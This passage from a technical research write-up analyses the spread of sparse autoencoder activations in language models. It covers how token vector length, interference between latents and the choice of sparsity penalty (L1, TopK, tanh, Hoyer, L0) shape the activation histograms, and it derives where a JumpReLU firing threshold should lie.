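to the variance of its log activations, as long as length is unrelated to the angle. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the context length that chanind-goodfire used, one start token 54.84 times as long as the others adds only 0.016 for a latent that fires equally often at every position. In the 64-token texts that Gao and colleagues used, one token ten times as long adds 0.08, or a bit under a quarter of the within-latent variance in the example above. The effect is largest for a latent that fires half the time on long vectors. With $K = 54.84$, length alone would then give it a log-spread of 2.0, though in the form of two separate peaks.

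Start tokens can dominate a squared-error loss while barely changing the width of a histogram on a log axis. In the 1,024-token sequence, if all the other vectors had the same length as one another, the start token would hold about 75% of the total squared length in Qwen2.5-3B and about 16% in Gemma-2-2b.

Excluding the first position doesn't always remove the problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the activity vector at particular tokens. The paper measured the share of total variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Excluding the first position reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Rescaling every vector is a safer way to remove the effect of length.

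The bulk of the histogram depends more on how much the lengths of ordinary tokens vary, which the ratios for start tokens don't reveal. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* provides some indirect evidence. It measures the ratio of the average activity vector's length to the overall size of the variation around it, before and after giving every token the same length. Equalising the lengths raised this ratio by a median factor of 5.3 across the layers of DINOv3-7B, a vision model, and 2.5 across those of GPT-2, but only 1.1 in ESM3, a protein model. If length is a major source of spread, autoencoders trained on unscaled vectors should have narrower activation histograms for ESM3 than for DINOv3. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

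Variation in the length of the activity vectors might even produce a true log-normal. The post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the average length grows roughly exponentially across the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. These averages exclude the start token, which behaves differently. Exponential growth means that each layer multiplies the length by some factor. For an autoencoder trained at one layer, average growth only shifts the histogram, but if the factor varied independently between tokens and layers, the central limit theorem would push the lengths towards a log-normal. A log-spread of 1 after 48 layers would need a standard deviation of about 0.14 in the logarithm of each layer's factor. This is conjecture, since the averages don't show how much the factor varies between tokens, or whether a token that grows quickly in one layer also does so in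 the next.

The multiplication by length is exact only without biases. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* uses an encoder that subtracts a vector $\mathbf{b}$ from the input and adds a bias afterwards. The two combine into one constant per latent:

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta_i, \qquad \beta_i = b_{\text{enc},i} - \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}.$$

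Both biases start at zero, so at initialisation doubling a vector doubles every pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged. After training, multiplying $\mathbf{x}$ by $c$ changes the pre-activation from $z_i$ to $c\,z_i + (1-c)\,\beta_i$. Suppose the constant $\beta_i$ is $-2$. A dot product of 5 gives an activation of 3, and doubling the vector raises it to 8, a factor of 2.7. A dot product of 2.2 gives an activation of 0.2, which doubling raises to 2.4, a factor of 12. A dot product of 1.5 leaves the latent inactive, but doubling the vector gives an activation of 1. With a negative constant, lengthening the vector therefore increases weak activations by a larger factor than strong ones and activates new latents. With a positive constant, weak activations grow by a smaller factor than strong ones. If the constants differ between latents, scaling the vector can also change which latents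 TopK keeps.

### Interference

Features outnumber dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and a latent will also respond somewhat to features it isn't meant to detect. In Gemma-2-2b, where $d = 2{,}304$, the dot product of an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with a random unit-length encoder row has a standard deviation of $\|\mathbf{x}\|/\sqrt{d}$, or about 2% of the vector's length.

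That is small, but an autoencoder has many latents. The autoencoders in chanind-goodfire's main experiments had 32,768 latents and a budget of 100 active latents per token. If their encoder rows were random, about 44 latents would exceed three standard deviations on every token by chance. Trained rows aren't random, so the true number could be much lower or higher, but there are clearly enough latents for interference to matter.

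The effect of interference on the histogram depends on the threshold. A ReLU latent with no bias passes every positive chance alignment, which produces a long lower tail. A threshold at three standard deviations of interference removes nearly all of them, and almost nine in ten of those that get through lie within 20% of the threshold, so they form a narrow pile at the left edge of the histogram.

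Interference also grows with the vector's length. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048 dimensions, a random row of length 1 typically has a dot product of about 1.2 ordinary vector lengths with a vector 54.84 times the ordinary length. On an ordinary token, even a perfectly aligned row of length 1 could reach only 1 ordinary vector length. Interference therefore produces small activations on ordinary tokens and may produce some of the largest ones on start tokens.

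Direct evidence from trained autoencoders is mostly anecdotal. Gao and colleagues suspected that the weaker activations of the first-position latent were interference. They also found a latent in GPT-2 small that fires on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest activations are on repetitive text, such as lists of dates, but a random sample of its activations usually looks unrelated to repetition. Gao and colleagues scaled every input vector to the same length, so vector length can't explain why either latent fires more strongly on some tokens than on others.

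There may be no natural boundary between weak presence and interference. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) needed a boundary to separate latents nearly at right angles to the activity vector from latents with strongly negative pre-activations. For autoencoders without learned thresholds, it chose an angular tolerance of 0.1 and called the choice pragmatic, because an enormous number of directions are nearly at right angles to any given vector. If the tolerance is in radians, it corresponds to 2.8 standard deviations of random interference in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and 6.4 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096. The same angle is therefore a far stricter test of chance alignment in the larger model.

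### Does the spread belong to the model or the autoencoder?

The differences in vector length come from the language model, since they exist before anyone trains an autoencoder. But a language model's vectors could differ in length even if the model had learned no concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) provide a suitable control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In two kinds of copy, the random weights had the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix. A third kind used the models' weights from before training.

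In many settings, the autoencoders trained on random models had reconstruction scores similar to those trained on real ones. Given short descriptions of the latents, another language model could also predict where they would fire about equally well for both. Heap and colleagues also measured the L1 norm. If this is the usual sum over latents, dividing it by 32, the number of active latents, gives their average activation. In the larger models, the copies that preserved the scale of the trained weights had L1 norms closer to the real model's than the copies with weights from before training. Average activation size may therefore depend heavily on the scale of the weights, whether or not they encode anything learned.

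An average doesn't show how widely activations vary, and the main results include no histogram of activation sizes. Heap and colleagues use a heavy-tailed distribution in a toy model, but they assume it as the input. The one clear difference they found was that latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. If much of the spread comes from concepts being present to varying degrees, single-token latents might have narrower histograms, which one could check with the same autoencoders.

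The best evidence for the autoencoder's role comes from Delisle and Tan, who trained TopK autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. In each run, a different set of latents combined to produce that direction, and their other components could cancel. The size of the latents' activations depends on how closely they align with the dominant direction. A single latent of length 1 pointing along that direction needs an activation equal to the length it must reproduce. Latents with a cosine of 0.1 to it, near the lower end of what Delisle and Tan count as aligned in GPT-2, need activations that sum to ten times as much.

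The TopK loss doesn't penalize activation size, so it doesn't favor solutions with a smaller total activation. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty in GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active latents hardly changed, from 64.00 to 63.47, and neither did the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction. The language model's vectors were therefore compatible with different sets of latents, and the training loss determined which set was learned. The penalty increased the number of partly aligned latents from 65 to 1,307 per run, but most of them now reappeared across runs. Delisle and Tan didn't compare histograms of activation sizes, so the penalty's effect on log-spread is unknown.

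Autoencoders can also create spread by merging features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that those with too few active latents mixed correlated features, even when the features' directions were at right angles. Allowing the directions to overlap made the results noisier without changing the pattern. Even if each feature always has the same strength, a latent that responds to feature A at 1 and to feature B at 0.4 fires at 1, 0.4 or 1.4, depending on which are present.

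Artificial data would make it possible to separate the spread of the features themselves from the spread the autoencoder adds, because the true spread can be set in advance. In *SynthSAEBench*, setting the standard deviation of every feature's magnitude to zero makes each feature fire at a constant strength. One could also make all features fire equally often and space their means evenly on a log axis from 1 to 10, which gives a log-spread of 0.66 between features and none within them. Any spread within a latent must then come from interference, merged features or other errors by the autoencoder. Repeating the training with TopK, JumpReLU and an L1 penalty would show how much spread each method adds.

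One test on a real language model is to train several autoencoders on the same tokens with different random starts and training losses, match their latents by decoder direction, and compare each pair's log-spread. If the spreads agreed, they would probably come from the language model. This comparison would leave out many latents, since only 44% to 68% of those in Delisle and Tan's autoencoders had a match in another run. Training on vectors of equal length would show how much of the spread comes from differences in length, and repeating these tests on Heap and colleagues' random models would show how much of the rest depends on what the language model has learned. A check that needs less compute is to keep a trained decoder, discard the encoder, and compute the activations with one of the older search methods. If the large activations stayed much the same while the small ones changed, the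 lower tail would mostly come from the encoder.

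## How do the training losses treat small and large activations?

The L1 penalty is a sum of activations, and the reconstruction error starts out close to a sum of their squares. An activation of 10 therefore adds 100 times as much to the penalty as an activation of 0.1, and initially about 10,000 times as much to the error. If activations are log-normal, a small share of them dominates both terms, and the size of that share depends only on the log-spread.

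### How a log-normal divides the loss

The earlier formulas for shares of a sum and of a sum of squares are two cases of one rule. If $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$, the largest fraction $q$ of log-normal activations holds a share

$$\Phi(m\sigma - z_q)$$

of the sum of $a^m$. Setting $m=1$ gives its share of the L1 penalty, and $m=2$ gives its share of the sum of squares. For the strongest tenth, $z_q = 1.28$.

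| | Share of the count (L0) | Share of the sum (L1) | Share of the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest tenth, $\sigma = 1$ | 10% | 39% | 76% |
| Strongest tenth, $\sigma = 2$ | 10% | 76% | 99.7% |
| Weakest half, $\sigma = 1$ | 50% | 16% | 2.3% |
| Weakest half, $\sigma = 2$ | 50% | 2.3% | 0.003% |

If the active features point at right angles to one another, the sum of their squared activations equals the reconstruction error of an autoencoder that outputs only its constant offset. Each feature that the autoencoder reproduces then lowers the error by that feature's squared activation. At $\sigma = 1$, an autoencoder could reproduce only the stronger half of all activations and still remove 97.7% of the error.

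Large activations affect training differently depending on why magnitudes vary. If latents differ in typical size, most of the error comes from a few strong features. If activity vectors differ in length, most of the error comes from a few tokens, regardless of which features are present. If a latent's strength varies widely between tokens, training fits its decoder direction mainly to its strongest examples.

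The same reasoning suggests an order of learning. Take one isolated feature that fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens with strength $a$, and suppose that the autoencoder reproduces it as $wa$. The factor $w$ is the product of an encoder strength and a decoder strength, which both start at the same small value. The expected squared error is $p_i\,\mathbb{E}[a^2](1-w)^2$, and under plain gradient descent with small steps

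$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 4\,p_i\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,w(1-w).$$

The time needed to learn the feature is inversely proportional to $p_i\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, which Gao and colleagues call importance. A feature ten times as strong as another would be learned 100 times as fast, and so would one that fires 100 times as often. In practice the difference in speed is probably smaller, because most SAEs are trained with the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients.

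This prediction is still theoretical for magnitudes. Bal (2026) provides some indirect support in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, which trained small networks to compress artificial features into a few dimensions. One network had 20 dimensions for 20 features, enough for each feature to have its own. When each feature was absent from 99% of inputs, the network learned these rare features slowly. About 82% of them still shared dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000.

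In another network, with 32 features and 8 dimensions, Bal weighted the squared error on each feature, making each weight 0.9 times the one before. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the ten with the lowest weights, which were all less than a tenth of the highest weight. Dividing a feature's squared error by ten is similar to making the feature about a third as strong, so this result suggests that weak features are more likely to be dropped when capacity is limited. But the networks weren't SAEs, and all the features had the same range of strengths.

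### One latent on its own

The sparsity penalty is easiest to understand for a single latent that overlaps with no other. Suppose its feature has strength $g$ on some token, and its decoder vector has length 1 and points in the right direction. An activation of $a$ then has a loss of

$$(g-a)^2 + \lambda S(a).$$

For the L1 penalty, $S(a) = a$, and the best activation is

$$a = \max(g - \lambda/2,\; 0).$$

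L1 thus subtracts the same amount, $\lambda/2$, from every activation and sets those no larger than this to zero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it sets a value of 0.1 to zero, halves a value of 0.2 and shrinks a value of 10 by 1%. A ReLU encoder can reproduce this rule exactly by lowering the latent's bias by $\lambda/2$.

An L0 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, however strong its activation. Leaving a latent inactive adds $g^2$ instead, so the latent should fire only when $g$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and its activation should then equal $g$.

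The other penalties in the table treat strong activations in ways that fall between these two. The table gives the activation with the lowest loss for each of three feature strengths, with $\lambda = 0.2$ throughout. The same $\lambda$ doesn't produce the same sparsity under every penalty, so the shapes matter more than the cut-offs.

| Penalty $S(a)$ | $g = 0.1$ | $g = 0.5$ | $g = 10$ | Weakest feature kept |
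|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: $a$ | 0 | 0.40 | 9.90 | 0.10 |
| Square root: $\sqrt{a}$ | 0 | 0.42 | 9.98 | 0.32 |
| Logarithmic: $\ln(1+a^2)$ | 0.083 | 0.43 | 9.98 | no cut-off |
| Tanh: $\tanh(4a)$ | 0 | 0.46 | 10.00 | 0.43 |
| L0: 1 if $a>0$ | 0 | 0.50 | 10.00 | 0.45 |

Subtracting a constant also changes the shape of the histogram of log activations. Suppose a feature's true strengths are log-normal with $\sigma = 1$, and L1 subtracts half the median strength. About 24% of the values become zero, and some of the rest end up just above zero. The 1st percentile of the remaining values is then 1.9 powers of ten below their median, while the 99th percentile is 1.1 powers of ten above it. For the original strengths, both distances are 1.0. An L1 autoencoder's activations could therefore fail a test for log-normality in the lower tail even if the true strengths of its features were log-normal.

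### Shrinkage in trained autoencoders

L1 tends to make activations too small, an effect called shrinkage or, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), feature suppression. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derived the constant subtraction for a feature that is either absent or present at a fixed strength, and tested the prediction on Pythia-70m, a small language model. Wright and Sharkey trained an L1 autoencoder on each layer and froze its encoder. Then they gave every latent an adjustable scale factor and trained the scale factors and the decoder without a sparsity penalty.

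The retraining reduced squared error by 8.8% on average and closed 24% of the perplexity gap, which is how much worse the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its own activity vectors. Training only the scale factors reduced squared error by 6% and closed 16% of the gap.

If L1 subtracts a constant, weak latents should need larger scale factors than strong ones. In layer 5, the correlation between a latent's scale factor and the logarithm of its average activation was −0.71. The average amount added to a latent's activation should be unrelated to the latent's strength, and that correlation was −0.08, although it rose to 0.38 when Wright and Sharkey controlled for firing frequency. Latents that fired more often also received larger scale factors (correlation 0.79), which the theory doesn't predict. So the formula predicts the main effect of strength but omits something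 related to frequency.

A scale factor is also a poor remedy if a latent's activations vary widely. Suppose a latent has true strengths of 10 and 0.2 on two tokens, and L1 reduces them to 9.9 and 0.1. The scale factor that minimises squared error is 1.01, because the larger activation dominates the sum of squares. It brings the 9.9 back to almost exactly 10 but raises the 0.1 only to 0.101, about half the true 0.2.

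Wright and Sharkey also found that reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the inputs in every layer but the last. That comparison overstates shrinkage, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, explain. Any imperfect reconstruction that is unbiased in scale has a smaller mean squared length than the inputs. They therefore used the ratio

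$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{x}]},$$

which equals 1 if no common rescaling of the reconstructions would lower the squared error, and is below 1 if they are too short. In L1 autoencoders $\gamma$ was below 1, and it fell further as $\lambda$ increased.

However, $\gamma$ is computed from squares, so it mostly reflects the largest activations, which L1 shrinks the least proportionally. Suppose again that L1 subtracts half the median strength from isolated, log-normal activations. At $\sigma = 1$, it sets 24% of them to zero and $\gamma$ is 0.91. At $\sigma = 2$, it sets 36% to zero and $\gamma$ is 0.999. $\gamma$ can therefore be close to 1 even when L1 erases a large share of weak activations.

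Rajamanoharan and colleagues' remedy, the Gated SAE, uses one encoder path to decide which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly. The two paths share their directions but have separate scales and biases. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path, the gate. A step function turns the gate's output into an on-off signal, which blocks the gradient from the main reconstruction error. The loss therefore also includes the error of a second reconstruction, made directly from the gate's positive pre-activations.

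Gated SAEs had $\gamma$ close to 1 and, in typical settings, needed about half as many active latents as L1 autoencoders for comparable reconstruction quality. Each training step took up to 50% more computation.

Gating corrects the size of active latents, but it doesn't necessarily restore the weak activations that L1 sets to zero. For an isolated feature, the gate's pre-activation has its own squared error and L1 penalty, so it settles at $g - \lambda/2$. If $g$ is at or below $\lambda/2$, the gate stays closed, just as a ReLU latent would stay at zero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 0.2 recovers its full size, but one of strength 0.1 stays at zero.

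Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from fixing shrinkage alone. On a one-layer language model, they froze an L1 autoencoder and learned a new scale and bias for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a Gated SAE. They concluded that Gated SAEs also learn better encoder and decoder directions. Gated SAEs are now mainly of historical interest. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK as the state of the art in efficiency.

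TopK doesn't penalise activation size, so it shouldn't shrink activations. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the decoder and the set of active latents on each token, then finding the non-negative activations that minimised squared error. This refitting raised activations on average in ReLU autoencoders trained with L1, but not in TopK autoencoders.

Bal repeated the test on artificial data with about four active latents per input. Refitting increased the L1 autoencoder's activations by 22.5% on average and cut its squared error by 91.2%. In the TopK autoencoder, the average activation fell by only 0.05%, but the squared error fell by 64.8%. Refitting therefore corrects other encoder errors as well as shrinkage, so the L1 penalty can't have caused all of the error that refitting removed from the L1 autoencoder. This may explain why Rajamanoharan and colleagues gained so little from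 their correction, which adjusted only two numbers per latent, whereas Bal refitted every activation on every input.

Results Anthropic published in April 2024 allow a rougher check on the theory of isolated latents. The team trained L1 autoencoders with different values of $\lambda$ on a four-layer language model's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

| $\lambda$ | L0 | Sum of activations | Average active latent (sum ÷ L0) |
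|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 1.44 |

The average strength of active latents rose as the penalty increased, presumably because losing weak activations raised the average more than shrinking the remaining ones lowered it. For isolated latents, this rise would also suggest that strengths have a heavier tail than an exponential distribution. If strengths were exponential, subtracting a larger constant and discarding the negative values would leave the average unchanged.

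But the latents in these autoencoders can't have been isolated. If they had been, raising $\lambda$ by 1 would have lowered the sum of activations by half of L0. The sum would then have fallen by at least 50 between $\lambda = 2$ and $\lambda = 5$, but it fell by only 11.

Overlap between latents is one possible reason. If $k$ active latents all have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, and the same latents stay active, L1 lowers the sum of their activations by

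$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

and not by $k\lambda/2$. With $k = 50$ and $\rho = 0.14$, the reduction is about an eighth as large, roughly what the table requires. Each value of $\lambda$ also had its own autoencoder with its own learned directions, which may account for some of the difference. Either way, $\lambda/2$ is a poor estimate of what L1 subtracts from a typical latent in a trained autoencoder.

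### Penalties that flatten out

In February 2024, Anthropic reported on a penalty meant to stop shrinkage without changing the architecture:

$$S(a) = \frac{A}{B}\tanh(Ba).$$

Near zero, this penalty has slope $A$, like an L1 penalty with weight $A$. For large activations it is flat, so shrinking them no longer reduces the loss. Autoencoders trained this way recovered more of the language model's performance at a given L0, often by a wide margin.

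The features were much harder to interpret, though. Many more latents fired frequently, some on more than 10% of tokens. Anthropic considered whether L1 works partly by penalising strong activations. In the simplest version of this idea, only the total pressure towards lower activations matters. If that were right, a large enough tanh penalty should have removed the frequent latents. It didn't, and Anthropic set the method aside.

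By January 2025, Anthropic was using a tanh penalty with JumpReLU. The penalty for one latent was

$$\lambda_S \tanh(c\,a), \qquad c = 4,$$

where $a$ is the activation multiplied by the decoder norm. At $a = 0.05$ the penalty is within about 1.5% of a straight line through the origin, and its slope is 96% of the slope at zero. At $a = 0.5$ the penalty has reached 96% of its maximum and its slope has fallen to 7%. Nearly the whole change from L1-like to L0-like behaviour therefore happens within one power of ten. The middle 95% of a log-normal covers 1.7 powers of ten at $\sigma = 1$ and 3.4 at $\sigma = 2$, so a single value of $c$ could treat some latents as L1 does and others as L0 does.

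The flat part of the tanh may matter more at Anthropic's settings, which scaled inputs to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$ and used a recommended $\lambda_S$ of around 10 to 20. With $\lambda_S = 20$, firing an isolated latent lowers the loss only if $g$ exceeds about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, or about 9% of the average vector length in a model with 2,304 dimensions. The tanh is completely flat in that range, so every isolated activation that lowers the loss would have the same penalty, as with L0.

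The steep part can still affect which latents survive training. Near zero, the penalty's slope is $\lambda_S c = 80$, while the squared error favours a larger activation with a slope of only $2g$. If an activation has fallen close to zero, gradient descent will keep it there unless $g$ exceeds 40, even where firing at full strength would give a lower loss. Anthropic increased $\lambda_S$ gradually from zero over the whole of training, which would let latents grow before the penalty became strong. (This calculation leaves out the JumpReLU threshold, which training adjusts at the same time.)

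Choosing $c$ gets harder as the range of activation sizes widens. One practitioner had this problem with cross-layer transcoders for the Qwen 3 language models. A cross-layer transcoder is similar to an SAE, but each latent has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The practitioner used the sum of these vectors' lengths as the decoder norm in the sparsity penalty. This widened the range of decoder norms, and therefore of effective activations, which made the coefficient inside the tanh harder to calibrate. The report was informal and gave no figures, but one would expect this difficulty from a penalty with a built-in scale.

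The slope of a square-root penalty decreases as activations grow but never reaches zero. The penalty reduces an isolated activation by $\lambda/(4\sqrt{a})$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the reduction is 0.016 for an activation near 10, compared with 0.1 under L1. Near zero the slope is infinite, so weak activations drop abruptly to zero. The weakest surviving feature has strength $1.5(\lambda/2)^{2/3}$ and loses a third of it.

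An early informal test on one layer of Pythia-70M-deduped fit the general pattern. A square-root penalty raised the median activation from 0.28 to 0.43 and made the reconstructions closer in length to the inputs. But it did worse than L1 once L0 was down to about 15, and it produced more latents that fired very rarely. Taking the square root twice gave worse results than taking it once.

*Representation Learning* (2012), a review of methods for learning features from data, traces the logarithmic penalty $\ln(1+a^2)$ to 1996 work by Olshausen and Field and calls it a close cousin of L1. Unlike L1, this penalty makes weak activations smaller without making them exactly zero, because its slope, $2a/(1+a^2)$, is zero at $a = 0$. An autoencoder trained with it would need another mechanism, such as a threshold, to produce exact zeros. The slope is greatest at $a = 1$ and then falls roughly as $2/a$,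 so strong activations shrink very little.

### Penalties that adapt to the size of activations

The Hoyer measure avoids a fixed unit by comparing two norms of the same activations. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use a version of it computed for each latent over the $n$ tokens in a batch:

$$H(\mathbf{z}_i) = \frac{\|\mathbf{z}_i - b_i\|_1/\|\mathbf{z}_i - b_i\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

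Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ contains the latent's values on all the tokens, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The measure is 0 if only one entry differs from the offset and 1 if all entries differ from it by the same amount. Multiplying every difference by a constant doesn't change the measure, so the autoencoder can't lower the penalty by shrinking a latent uniformly.

The penalty can still shrink a single activation. If the offset is zero and all activations are positive, it pushes activations below $\mathbb{E}[a^2]/\mathbb{E}[a]$ down and those above it up. For a log-normal distribution, this boundary is $\exp(1.5\sigma^2)$ times the median. At $\sigma = 1$ that is about 4.5 times the median, so the penalty would push about 93% of the latent's activations down and the other 7% up.

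The Hoyer measure may therefore help to create the wide spread that a researcher wants to explain. For a latent with firing frequency $p_i$ and log-normal magnitudes, it is approximately

$$\sqrt{p_i}\;e^{-\sigma^2/2}$$

in a large batch. Increasing $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 lowers the penalty as much as making the latent fire 20 times less often. The reconstruction error limits how far training can exploit this, and Dooms and colleagues' bilinear latents can be negative, so the calculation applies to them only loosely. But if an autoencoder trained with this penalty had heavy-tailed activations, one would first have to rule out the penalty as the cause.

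Chaudhry and colleagues keep the L1 penalty but give each latent its own weight. They track a running average of each latent's activation and divide the mean for the most active latents by that average. The latent's weight is this ratio raised to a power and kept between fixed limits. Latents with a high average activation therefore get a small penalty, and their activations shrink little. The weights stay equal at the start of training, because otherwise a latent that happened to be inactive early on would get the maximum penalty and never recover.

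The running average includes tokens on which the latent is inactive, so it depends on both how strongly and how often the latent fires. A latent that fires at strength 10 on one token in 100,000 has an average of 0.0001. One that fires at strength 0.1 on a tenth of tokens has an average of 0.01. If the power is 1 and neither weight reaches a limit, the stronger latent has 100 times the penalty weight. Each latent has only one weight, so L1 still shrinks its weak activations by a larger proportion than its strong ones.

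Their loss also includes an L2 penalty, the sum of squared activations multiplied by its own coefficient $\lambda_2$. For an isolated latent, and with their convention of halving the squared error, this penalty divides the activation by $1+2\lambda_2$, which shifts the histogram of log activations without changing its shape. The penalty is meant to make the best activations change less abruptly when the input changes, so that a simple encoder can learn to predict them. On artificial data whose features had very similar directions, the full method left about 41% of latents dead, compared with more than 95% for TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the adaptive weights remove shrinkage bias, but their argument applies to an idealised setting.

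### Input normalisation

The balance between the squared error and each sparsity penalty above depends on the units of the input. Multiplying every activity vector by $c$ multiplies the squared error by $c^2$ and an L1 penalty by $c$, but leaves an L0 penalty unchanged. Keeping the same balance therefore requires multiplying $\lambda$ by $c$ for L1 and by $c^2$ for L0. A tanh penalty requires multiplying $\lambda_S$ by $c^2$ and dividing the coefficient inside the tanh by $c$.

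Anthropic scales each dataset by a single constant so that a given value of $\lambda$ has the same effect for language models of different sizes and does not need retuning. This equalises the average vector length between datasets but preserves differences in length between tokens, so the long vectors at the start of a text keep their large share of the squared error.

The choice of average matters when a few vectors are very long. In the earlier Qwen2.5-3B example, the first of 1,024 vectors is 54.84 times as long as the others, which raises the average length by only 5% but makes the average squared length 3.9 times as large. In some experiments, Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided the squared error by the average squared length so that settings would transfer better between models. With vectors like those in the example, including the first position in that average would reduce the weight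 of errors on ordinary tokens to about a quarter, relative to the sparsity penalty, which is equivalent to multiplying $\lambda$ by 3.9 for nearly every token.

Giving every vector the same length, as Gao and colleagues and Chaudhry and colleagues do, avoids the problem. The squared error, measured in the original units, becomes

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2},$$

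so a 10% error in length counts equally on a short vector and a long one. The sparsity penalty changes as well. For an isolated latent, L1 now erases activations below $\lambda\|\mathbf{x}\|/2$ in the original units, and a feature of fixed absolute strength may survive on a short vector but disappear on a long one.

Rescaling every token's vector to the same length also makes the loss less concentrated on the largest activations, if differences in length contributed to the spread. Suppose the pooled activations are log-normal with $\sigma = 1$, and 36% of the variance of their logarithms comes from independent, log-normal differences in vector length. Rescaling reduces $\sigma$ to 0.8, and the share of the sum of squares that comes from the largest tenth of activations falls from 76% to 62%.

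The autoencoder then loses the information in the length, so its latents are the same for two tokens whose vectors point in the same direction, even if one vector is ten times as long. One can store the original length and multiply the reconstruction by it, but the length is then a separate number that no latent represents.

How much this matters depends on how the language model uses the vector's length. Most current models normalise the vector before each layer, so a layer's input depends mainly on the vector's direction. But the layer adds its output to the unnormalised vector, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. An autoencoder trained on vectors of equal length can therefore describe a layer's input, but not how easily later layers can change the vector's direction.

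## Where should the firing threshold lie, and how is it learned?

Under an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, an isolated latent should fire only when its feature's strength exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. A JumpReLU latent can follow this rule exactly if its threshold $\theta$ has the right value, but training must find that value by gradient descent. The gradient depends on how many activations lie close to the threshold, and therefore on the shape of their distribution.

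### The best threshold for an isolated latent

Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1, no other latent overlaps with it, and its pre-activation $z$ equals the strength of its feature. The latent adds $z^2$ to the loss if $z$ is positive but below $\theta$, and $\lambda$ if $z$ is above it. With $p(z)$ as the density of the pre-activation over all tokens, the expected loss is

$$L(\theta) = \int_0^{\theta} z^2\,p(z)\,dz + \lambda\int_{\theta}^{\infty} p(z)\,dz ,$$

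and its derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = (\theta^2-\lambda)\,p(\theta).$$

Raising the threshold $\theta$ slightly zeroes only the activations just above $\theta$. Each of them then adds $\theta^2$ to the squared error and removes $\lambda$ from the sparsity penalty. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is therefore negative below $\sqrt{\lambda}$ and positive above it, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$ whatever the shape of the activation density $p$.

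*AbsTopK* (2025) starts from sparsity penalties and shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are each the proximal operator of some penalty, meaning that each gives the activations that minimise squared error plus that penalty.

The distribution affects how fast the threshold moves. Near the optimum, the gradient is about $2\sqrt{\lambda}\,p(\sqrt{\lambda})\,(\theta-\sqrt{\lambda})$, so plain gradient descent is slow if few activations lie near $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Rare features have low density everywhere. If two features have the same distribution of strengths, but one appears on one token in 100 and the other on one in 100,000, the threshold for the rarer feature's latent moves 1,000 times more slowly.

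The distribution also determines how many activations the threshold removes. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the best threshold is 0.1. If a feature's activations are log-normal with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 2$, this threshold removes 12.5% of them, but only about a ten-millionth of their sum of squares.

| $\lambda$ | Best $\theta$ | Activations removed, $\sigma=1$ | Sum of squares removed, $\sigma=1$ | Activations removed, $\sigma=2$ | Sum of squares removed, $\sigma=2$ |
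|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.0008% | 12.5% | 0.00001% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 50% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 10 | 98.9% | 62% | 87.5% | 0.2% |

Some latents' activations form two separate peaks. The density between the peaks is close to zero, so a threshold there barely moves during training. But its exact position hardly affects the loss, because it removes the same activations anywhere in the gap.

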